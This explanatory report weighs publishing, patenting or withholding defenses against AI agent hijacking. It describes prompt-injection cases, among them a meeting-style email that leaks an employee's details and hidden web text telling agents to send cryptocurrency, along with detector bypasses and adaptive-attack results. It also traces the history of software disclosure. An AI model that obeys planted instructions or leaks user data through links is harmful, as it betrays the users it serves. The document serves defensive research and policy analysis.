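# Publishing, patenting or withholding defenses against AI agent hijacking

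## Agent hijacking and what a developer has to decide

An AI agent is an AI model that reads outside material and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a code runner. Agent hijacking means making an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Attackers usually do this by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in source code. Companies that offer agents build defenses against this, and in doing so they learn how well the defenses work, where they fail and what attackers are trying. They then have to decide what to make public. A published defense can protect the users of other companies' agents, but attackers can also study it.

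### How outside text takes control

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. When a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's mail, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of every message all go into that one sequence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, explains how attackers exploit this. They put instructions inside what looks like ordinary working material and leave it where an agent will take it in as data.

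*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker only has to put text where the agent will look. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's conversation with the user. Anyone can send mail to an inbox that an agent reads, and coding agents read files and comments that strangers wrote. The survey cites tests of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor in which 50–80% of attacks succeeded. Chatbots that search the web run some of this risk too. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents run more of it because they draw on more sources and act on what they find with less human checking.

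Early injections were often blunt orders to the model, but newer ones look more like confidence tricks. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The email read like a routine follow-up to an office meeting, but one of the tasks it listed would send an employee's personal details to an outside address. The attack worked in 50% of trials when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler also found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency.

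### Why no complete fix exists

Prompt injection most closely resembles SQL injection, a flaw programmers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Early web applications inserted whatever a visitor typed directly into a query, so a visitor could run their own commands by typing a fragment of SQL. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes the solution, called a prepared statement. The developer writes the query in advance with placeholders for the visitor's input, and the database engine always treats that input as data, not as a command.

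In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned web-security specialists in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the likeness between the two attacks would mislead them. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts each token from all the text so far, and a stranger's sentence enters that prediction in the same way as the developer's. Training can make the model favor the developer's text, and labels can show where outside text begins. Both lower the odds of a hijack without ruling it out. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can always trick into misusing its privileges, and keeping it away from any job where the remaining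 risk would be intolerable.

The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in July 2026. His post *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* called prevention impossible in the general case. A reader commented that this may be true only of models that take in one undifferentiated stream of tokens, and that other designs seem possible. The objection has some support. Red Hat describes a technique called ASIDE that marks each data token by rotating its numerical representation by a fixed amount. But the model still has to learn from training what the mark means, and Red Hat considers the technique promising though imperfect. Another method trains models to rank instructions by their source. Its best test result was around 95%, and Red Hat regards one failure in twenty as too many. No complete fix exists today, but nobody has shown that one is impossible.

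Attacks have become much harder to land on the best models. Schneier reported that on one injection benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor and 16.5% against the best model from any other company. According to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. Patient attackers may still get through despite low rates on a fixed test. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A developer should therefore expect bypasses, meaning attacks that get past its defenses, for as long as it offers the product.

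### Detectors and design-level defenses

*AgentSys* (2026) sorts existing defenses into three layers: training the model to be harder to mislead, detecting hostile text before the model reads it, and controlling what the agent can do. Detection and control are guardrails, which are safeguards the developer puts around the model.

A detector tries to recognize attack text and block it. The simplest kind is a second model that is asked only whether a text is an attack. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) tested filtering models such as Llama Guard this way, asking them whether pieces of text were attempts to override an assistant's instructions or plant malicious behavior in the assistant.

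Recognizing an attack is sometimes very hard. The office-style email that worked against ChatGPT contained no obvious sign of one. A detector could have caught it only by identifying its claim of authority as false, which OpenAI likens to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter also has to be fast, so it is usually a smaller model than the one it protects. Red Hat notes that attackers exploit this gap by wrapping instructions in a puzzle or role-play that only the larger model can decode.

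A design-level defense limits what an agent can do even after an attacker has fooled it. One example is the link check OpenAI describes in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). If a hijacked agent opens a web address with the user's phone number written into it, whoever runs the site can read the number in the server's log, and the user may notice nothing. OpenAI therefore uses a crawler with no access to anyone's conversations to build an index of public web addresses. Before the agent opens a link on its own, the system looks for that exact address in the index. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, so the agent may open it. For any other address, the system either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI decided against simply trusting well-known sites, partly because many of them forward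 visitors elsewhere.

The link check has a great advantage over a detector because it does not have to judge whether a text is malicious. But it covers only one danger. OpenAI states that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy, and a hijacked agent can do plenty of harm without opening a link.

Broader design rules protect against more attacks but limit more of what an agent can do. David C relays one from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would take away every tool that a stranger should not control from an agent that reads mail from strangers. Much of the appeal of an email agent is that it can read a message and then act on it, so few developers will want to apply the rule in full.

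### An invented example: the email assistant

In this invented example, a company sells an email assistant that faces 10,000 hijack attempts a month. Its detector stops 95% of them, and a separate rule blocks links to web addresses not seen before. The company has an archive of 2,000 caught messages and knows of 40 bypasses.

The detector thus stops 9,500 attempts a month and lets 500 through to the model. Some of those 500 still fail, because the model may not follow the planted instructions and the link rule stops attempts to smuggle data out through a new address. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants, is therefore at most 5%.

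That sounds comfortable until one looks at it from the attacker's side. If every message had an independent 5% chance of passing the detector, someone who sent 20 different messages would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The total is sensitive too. Should attackers learn enough to push the detector's rate from 95% down to 90%, the number of attempts reaching the model would double to 1,000 a month. (A real developer would know less than this one. It can count what its detector catches, but it hears about the rest only through complaints, investigations and its own testing.)

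### Five kinds of information

The developer of the email assistant could disclose the method, its settings and weights, the attack archive, the known bypasses, and the measured success rates. Each has its own risks and uses, so the developer can treat each one differently.

The method is the idea of the defense and the way its parts fit together. A developer can explain it in more or less detail. OpenAI describes its link check in a few sentences on a help page for ChatGPT users, at more length in its blog post, and in full in a technical paper. When it introduced an early version in December 2023, OpenAI did not make clear how the check judged an address safe. An outside researcher still worked out parts of the process, found bypasses and presented some of them at a security conference in 2024. The same researcher later welcomed the paper's transparency in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains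 URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

Settings are details such as the exact question put to a filtering model, or the score at which the detector blocks a message. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a detector's weights can run it on their own machine and reword a message until it passes. This is a convenient way to build an adaptive attack, which is one developed against a particular defense. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so a developer who watches for failed attempts may catch them early. The developer loses that warning when attackers test on their own machines, because the failed attempts don't appear in the developer's logs.

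The attack archive is the developer's collection of attacks it has caught or found in testing, here the 2,000 messages. Other companies could use it to train and test their own detectors. Attackers could try the messages on assistants with weaker protection. CAISI reports that attacks which succeeded against the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, which suggests that this would often work. The archive may also contain users' private correspondence. A developer can share the archive with chosen recipients without publishing it. CAISI, for example, was to receive data from the competition, including the participants' attack strategies, to improve its security measurements.

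The 40 known bypasses are more sensitive than the archive because they still work. Publishing one tells attackers what to send until the developer closes the gap. Withholding it leaves customers, and any other company that uses a similar detector, unaware of the risk. The software industry has established routines for handling this tension, including CVE records, which are numbered entries in a public catalog of software flaws. Some developers also disclose weaknesses voluntarily. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges in its paper on the link check that there is a way around it that remains open.

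Measured success rates reveal the least about how to attack, and they help customers choose between products. They can also mislead, because they depend on what the developer counted and how many tries the attacker got. VentureBeat compared figures that two companies published in spring 2026. Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a score for resistance to attacks OpenAI already knew, on one type of connection. When CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the email assistant's developer advertised only that it "stops 95% of attacks", the claim would be true, but a customer could easily think that a persistent attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding, when repeated tries would raise that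 chance.

### Publishing, patenting and withholding

Publishing means making information available to anyone, whether in a paper, blog post or code release. CAISI, for example, published its improvements to AgentDojo, a free framework for testing agents against hijacking. Patenting means obtaining a temporary legal right to stop others from using an invention. A patent can cover a method, such as a new kind of detector, but not a success rate or a list of bypasses. Withholding means keeping information from the public, though the developer may share it in confidence with a few recipients.

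A developer can combine these choices, for example by publishing how a detector works but withholding its settings and weights. The developer of the email assistant could apply for a patent on its link rule, then publish a paper about the rule, give the archive to two other email companies under a confidentiality agreement, and keep the 40 bypasses secret while it works on them.

A developer cannot patent a method and also keep it secret, because the applicant has to describe the invention in a document that the patent office makes public. A developer can, however, withhold a method at first and disclose it later. OpenAI ran its link check for about two years before explaining it. Publication cannot be reversed in the same way, because a developer cannot recall a paper or a set of weights once other people have copies.

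## How software security came to disclose flaws

Most software companies now follow roughly the same routine, called coordinated disclosure, when an outsider finds a flaw in a product. The finder reports it privately, the company repairs it, and the details become public after the repair or after a deadline. Developers of AI agents have inherited this routine, which took about twenty years of argument to develop. The people who developed it designed it for software that a company could repair.

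### From secrecy to full disclosure

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of flaws and passed them to vendors. CERT/CC normally waited until the vendor had a fix before publishing an advisory, a notice describing the flaw, the affected versions and what users should do. Vendors had no obligation to hurry, and system administrators complained that fixes came late or never and that the advisories were too vague to help them check their own machines.

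Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 for people who wanted details of security flaws. Its subscribers practiced full disclosure, which means publishing everything known about a flaw immediately, often with code that exploits it. They argued that attackers were already trading the same information and that vendors acted only when someone embarrassed them. The Boston hacker group L0pht displayed on its website a Microsoft remark dismissing a flaw as "completely theoretical", and added that it had been turning theoretical flaws into practical attacks since 1992.

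The case against publishing exploit code gained ground in 2001, when the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. Scott Culp, who ran the company's security response center, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that published exploit code had given the people who wrote the worms a blueprint. But Microsoft had already released patches for the flaws, and the worms spread because so many users had not installed them. Publishing exploit code did its damage between the release of a patch and its installation, and most later changes to the rules deal with that interval.

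By the late 1990s defenders also had more information about flaws than they could match up, because each vendor, scanning tool and database used its own names. An administrator with two scanners could not easily tell whether they had found the same flaw or two different ones. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, proposed a shared list in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999). MITRE launched the catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), in September 1999 with 321 entries. Each entry held little more than a number and a short description, so companies could keep selling their own databases while using the same number for the same flaw.

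### Deadlines

CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would stop waiting for vendors and, from October 9, publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already exploiting a flaw or when fixing it meant changing an established standard. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, complained in Government Technology that the silence helped attackers, who don't need 45 days, but he conceded that CERT/CC would draw criticism whatever it did. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the 45-day deadline for publication.

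The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a team that Google created in 2014 to find unknown flaws in widely used software. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date. As Google Project Zero (2019) explains, they did this for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days, after which it would publish regardless. (Project Zero reserves the word "coordinated" for the older arrangement, in which the vendor sets the date. Most people now use it for deadlines too.)

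Vendors mostly met the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero counted from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more within a 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 with no fix available. It maintains that publishing them did little to help attackers, because a report usually covers one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have found a substitute for that link. These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how fast vendors would have moved without a deadline. The team's earlier experience with open-ended waits suggests that vendors would have been slower.

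Project Zero has since revised its rules to deal with slow installation. In 2020 it published on day 90 even if the vendor had released a fix earlier, hoping that vendors would patch faster to give users more time to install. Willis (2021) reported for the team that patching times had not changed much. From 2021 the team withheld the details of a flaw for 30 days after a timely fix, a schedule called "90+30". The deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Willis hoped to shorten the schedule to 84+28 in 2022, but it was still 90+30 when Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. This alerts companies that build products on someone else's code and might otherwise not know that a fix is coming.

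The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first issued in 2014 and revised in 2018, covers how vendors should receive reports of flaws and publish advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they should investigate and fix the flaws. Neither sets a deadline in days, so vendors and finders have to agree on one themselves.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

The timing of disclosure is harder to settle when a flaw affects many companies. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found such a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use.

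A DNS server that doesn't have an address queries another server and attaches a random number, one of 65,536, to the query. It accepts the first answer that carries the same number. An attacker can send many forged answers with different numbers, trying to match the right one before the real answer arrives. Engineers had thought this impractical because after a failed attempt the server stores the real answer and may not query that name again for hours. Kaminsky realized that an attacker could get a new attempt each time by asking about names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. A successful forgery could then take over all of example.com. If 100 forgeries arrive before the real answer in each attempt, the attacker has a 50% chance of success after about 450 attempts, which a program can make in minutes.

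Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, who had led work on the most widely used DNS software. *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* (Joshua Davis, 2008) describes how sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters on March 31, 2008, to plan a repair. They agreed on an embargo, a period in which those who know of a flaw keep it secret, and kept to it for 99 days. On July 8, Microsoft, Cisco and other vendors released patches together. A patched server sends each question from a randomly chosen port (a numbered channel on the machine), which the attacker must also guess. This raised the number of combinations to as many as four billion, and the number of races from 450 to about 30 million.

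The patch randomized ports, which defends against many kinds of forgery, so anyone who studied it could see that the flaw involved guessing but not what had made guessing practical. Kaminsky told the public that a serious flaw existed, but he kept the method secret and asked other researchers not to speculate until a conference talk on August 6. Some objected that they couldn't assess a risk that nobody would explain. On July 21 Thomas Dullien, who writes as Halvar Flake, published a guess that came close. Matasano Security, which already knew the details, then posted a full explanation and quickly took it down, but copies had spread. Two days later a working exploit appeared in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing and attacking systems.

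Administrators got 13 days to patch instead of 29, and many used them. Among visitors who tested their DNS servers on Kaminsky's website, the share with a vulnerable server fell from 86% in the first days after the release to 52% by July 24, though people who visit such a site are probably more careful than most. The secret had lasted more than three months among people working on the repair, but it lasted less than two weeks once every researcher knew there was something to find.

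### What studies of disclosure found

Economists at Carnegie Mellon tested whether disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure raised the likelihood of a vendor releasing a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. The study was observational, so the flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show, although a second data set gave consistent results.

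Vendors have a financial reason to respond. In a study of stock prices, Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a software vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its product. The loss was larger if the vendor had no patch ready.

Disclosure also affects attackers. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used data from honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break in. Flaws that were both public and patched drew more attacks on average than flaws that were secret, or public but unpatched. When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks spiked and then declined, probably because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw. When a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell.

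Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied the same problem with data from 11 million computers. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Secrecy had not protected these early victims, but disclosure drew in many more attackers, and attacks on the flaws grew by anything from twofold to 100,000-fold.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla asked whether researchers should look for flaws at all. Each disclosure does some harm, because attackers use it against people who are slow to patch. It also prevents attackers from later exploiting the flaw in secret against people who have patched. But if a program contains a vast number of flaws, attackers would probably never have found the disclosed one, and removing it hardly reduces the supply. Rescorla found no clear decline in how often people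 reported flaws in several operating systems as the systems aged.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) replied with better data in *Milk or Wine*. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, a free operating system, to the versions that introduced them. About 62% had been there since the start of the period. Reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer over time, so the flaws were running out, but slowly. Half of them took at least 2.6 years to be found. OpenBSD's developers are unusually strict about security, and a less carefully written program might not improve in the same way.

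Rescorla's argument also depends on how often two people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the yearly rate at 15–20% for browsers and other widely studied software. At these rates, a finder who stays silent for 90 days takes a modest risk that someone else will find the flaw in that time.

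### What AI changed in 2026

Those estimates cover a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit flaws on its own, and AI companies began using such models to check important software. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws in CVE records from 21 large software organizations, and the total for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before April. Some of the rise may reflect more people looking, and growth had begun earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 18,247 new records of all severities by mid-April, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025.

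This gives reasons both to lengthen and to shorten the 90-day norm. Maintainers have more reports to check and may need longer, while attackers need less time because AI models can compare a program before and after a patch and work out what the patch repaired. Securonix writes that after a WordPress flaw became public in July 2026, two teams reproduced the full attack over the weekend. Exploit code produced with AI help was on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before most administrators had patched. Project Zero's 30-day wait after a fix was meant to give users time to install it.

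PHP's security team has felt both pressures. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose language is known, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). Two flaws in it let an attacker run code on some servers without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one in 2024. The team couldn't agree on a fix because every option risked breaking existing software or creating a new weakness, and the work stalled for months. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem.

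The patches came out 71 days later, within Project Zero's deadline. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, the details would have been due on September 25. The developers opened their proposed fix for review that same day, according to the timeline in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026).

Close to 100 vendors took part in the embargo so that they could have fixed versions ready, but the secret got out in several ways. On October 16 one of the original researchers told the software company Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) that the company found the flaw itself that night with an AI model and a basic prompt. On October 20 a forum user posted the CVE numbers, and explains in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke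 the PHP news embargo comes clean* that they were unaware of any restriction. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake about five hours after the numbers began to spread. The PHP team moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21, more than six hours after Chainguard shipped its own fixed builds.

Lorenc argued in his defense that other vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those vendors had seen only people probing. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), but the attempt may not have succeeded. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end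 it. Lorenc also said that Chainguard had found the flaw with little effort. That argument is harder to dismiss, since an attacker who heard the same hint could have found it too.

The leak also led to some bad advice for defenders. The most common tip was to switch off a setting that matters for only one of the two flaws, and Daubois found that none of the write-ups included the main temporary measure from PHP's advisory. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attack activity began shortly after the patches came out. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

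Calif and OpenAI may have found the flaw at the same time partly because Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program. Even so, two parties reported it on the same day, and a third found it overnight from a hint. If such quick rediscovery becomes common, Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone weakens, because attackers with similar tools would find them anyway. Long embargoes become riskier for the same reason.

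### Four conditions, and whether agent hijacking meets them

Coordinated disclosure needs a known owner to receive the report, a real fix, numbered versions so users can tell whether they have the flaw, and time to install the fix before attackers learn to exploit the flaw. Agent hijacking meets some of these conditions better than others.

If a tester gets a malicious email past the invented email assistant's detector, the company that sells the assistant is clearly responsible for the problem. Responsibility is less clear when the same email also hijacks other companies' agents, and the finder has to work out whom to tell. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers who discover AI flaws didn't know which reporting channels existed, and that organizations don't pass on the reports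 they receive by default. Kaminsky could get the main DNS vendors to agree on one date, but someone with an attack that works on many AI models has to report it to each developer separately.

Whether a flaw has a real fix depends on the defense. If a programming mistake makes the assistant's link rule treat some new web addresses as old ones, the company can correct the code, test it and publish the details, as it would for any other software. The company can also retrain the detector on a message that fooled it, but an attacker may get through again with new wording.

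A fix doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Random ports only made forged DNS answers less likely to succeed, but they multiplied the attacker's work by up to about 65,000. Retraining that raised the detector's success rate from 95% to 97.5% would only double the attacker's work, from an average of 20 messages per successful attack to 40. When a 90-day deadline expires on a bypass like this, the finder may be publishing an attack that still works. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a mitigation step for problems that nobody can fix, and mitigation is the best a developer can do for most detector bypasses.

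Fixes for conventional software can also be incomplete. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's maintainers patched seven more critical flaws on November 19, and that one of those patches completed an October fix that had left part of the problem open. But the maintainers could repair the remaining error in the code.

A version number often doesn't identify the flawed software when an agent runs on a company's own servers. PHP's maintainers could tell everyone on the 8.4 series to install 8.4.27. The email assistant's developer might change the model, its instructions or the detector's threshold at any time without giving customers a new version number. Longpre and colleagues found that developers want to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Coding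 agents that people install on their own machines usually have version numbers, so an advisory can tell users what to update.

Fixes for hosted agents are easier to install. Distributors have to package a PHP fix and administrators have to install it, but the email assistant's developer can protect every customer at once by updating its own servers. Its customers therefore gain little from a further 30 days of secrecy. Other companies with similar detectors may still be vulnerable, though, and they will have had no time to prepare unless someone has warned them.

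## Estimating whether a disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

Deadlines and embargoes determine when the details of a flaw become public. A developer with a working guardrail, or an archive of attacks it has caught, must first decide whether publishing would help attackers more than it helps other defenders. Cryptography and security law offer general rules for this decision, and experiments on agent defenses since 2025 have produced measurements for testing those rules.

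### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

An army can change a key quickly, but changing the whole cipher means re-equipping everyone who uses it, and a design that thousands of people use will eventually leak. Internet encryption today uses public algorithms that researchers have attacked for decades, and each user keeps a private key.

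Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing defenses and doesn't oblige anyone to publish them. A defense that satisfies it loses little when its design becomes public. The principle assumes that the designer can confine all the necessary secrecy to one small part that is easy to replace. The hypothetical email assistant's link rule needs hardly any secrecy, because an attacker who has read the rule still can't make the assistant open an address it has never seen. The detector doesn't fit this assumption, because it has no key for an attacker to recover. The attacker only needs to find one of the many messages that pass it.

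### Swire's model

Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while the military has long warned that loose lips sink ships. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tries to work out when each is right. He contrasts a high wall, which works even though everyone can see it, with a pit covered by leaves, which works only on people who don't know where it is.

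How long a secret defense stays useful depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they learn. Few people storm a castle twice because each attempt takes so much effort, but probing a firewall takes almost none. Swire cites a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on military computers. At that rate, a defense that stops only the first ten attackers won't work for long.

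Attackers can also attack the email assistant repeatedly with little effort, but its developer has some control over how much they learn. Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected to one of Swire's examples, arguing that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes Swire's reply that this isn't always so, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system. A hosted detector fits this exception as long as its weights stay private.

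Swire also imagines a defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks, so that the attackers' map is always out of date. Frequent retraining similarly makes attackers' knowledge of a detector out of date. This makes secrecy about the current version more valuable and publishing an old version less harmful.

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* outlines the fuller model that Swire published in 2004. The model sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

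| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclose |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: depends on which effect is larger |

The argument for open source assumes that disclosure gives attackers little, improves the design of defenses and spreads good defenses to others. Swire warns that any of these assumptions can fail. They look sound for the link rule. The attack archive probably belongs under information sharing, because publishing it would help both attackers and defenders. In such cases, Swire's model shows that disclosure helps both sides, but not which it helps more. The model has "high/low" rankings where one might want numbers, as Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) observed.

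### Why AI research may differ from software flaws

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of its largest GPT-2 text generator, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments work for software because a patch is usually quick to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads easily. But AI misuse often exploits something that people can't or won't change. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited the habit of recognizing people by their voices, which no patch can remove.

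Agent hijacking falls between weaknesses that are easy to fix and those that are hard to fix. The developer can update an agent centrally, but removing the weakness would also remove much of what makes the agent useful.

Shevlane and Dafoe propose asking whether attackers and defenders would each have obtained the knowledge without the publication, and whether they can use it. Attackers might have found it themselves or learned it from each other. For defenders, the knowledge is useful if it leads to a solution that works and can spread. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A published insight is most useful to experts who were close to reaching it, while finished code helps people who could never have written it.

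Shevlane and Dafoe cite an experiment with Grover, a generator of fake news articles, as a reason not to make detectors freely available. The team that built Grover also built a detector for such articles. When the team used it to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

They tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does for software flaws. This conclusion mostly concerns research that gives attackers a new ability, such as generating text. Guardrails are defenses, so a developer who asks the same questions about them may reach a different answer. They also consider only the security benefits of open research, and they reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. They want researchers to choose the policy they would like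 the whole field to follow.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere released the best-known test of what happens when attackers study a defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to break 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks. Two of these, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against users who misuse a model themselves. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection:

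- Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request.
- StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Most of the defenses' creators had reported attack success rates near zero. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, the agent-testing framework, but an adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. Data Sentinel's creators had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past both it and StruQ every time. Their attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 96–98% of the time against RPO.

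On AgentDojo the researchers compared a fixed, widely known attack with an automated search that kept rewriting its attack in response to feedback. These are the results for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
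| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The adaptive column gives the share of tasks in which the search found at least one working attack within 800 tries. This is a much harsher test than the one behind the email assistant's 5%, which counts single attempts. The detectors did slow the search, and PIGuard more than tripled the number of tries the search needed. Results also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defense and 49% with PIGuard.

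People did better than the search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the humans because it sets up to several hundred people against a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

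But most submissions failed. In the one task used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions worked against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, and 0.4% worked with MELON in place. MELON did not produce a similar drop for GPT-5. A determined attacker can thus break a defense that still stops most ordinary attempts, so a developer counting hijacks per month has to consider both kinds of attack.

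### How much secrecy could have bought

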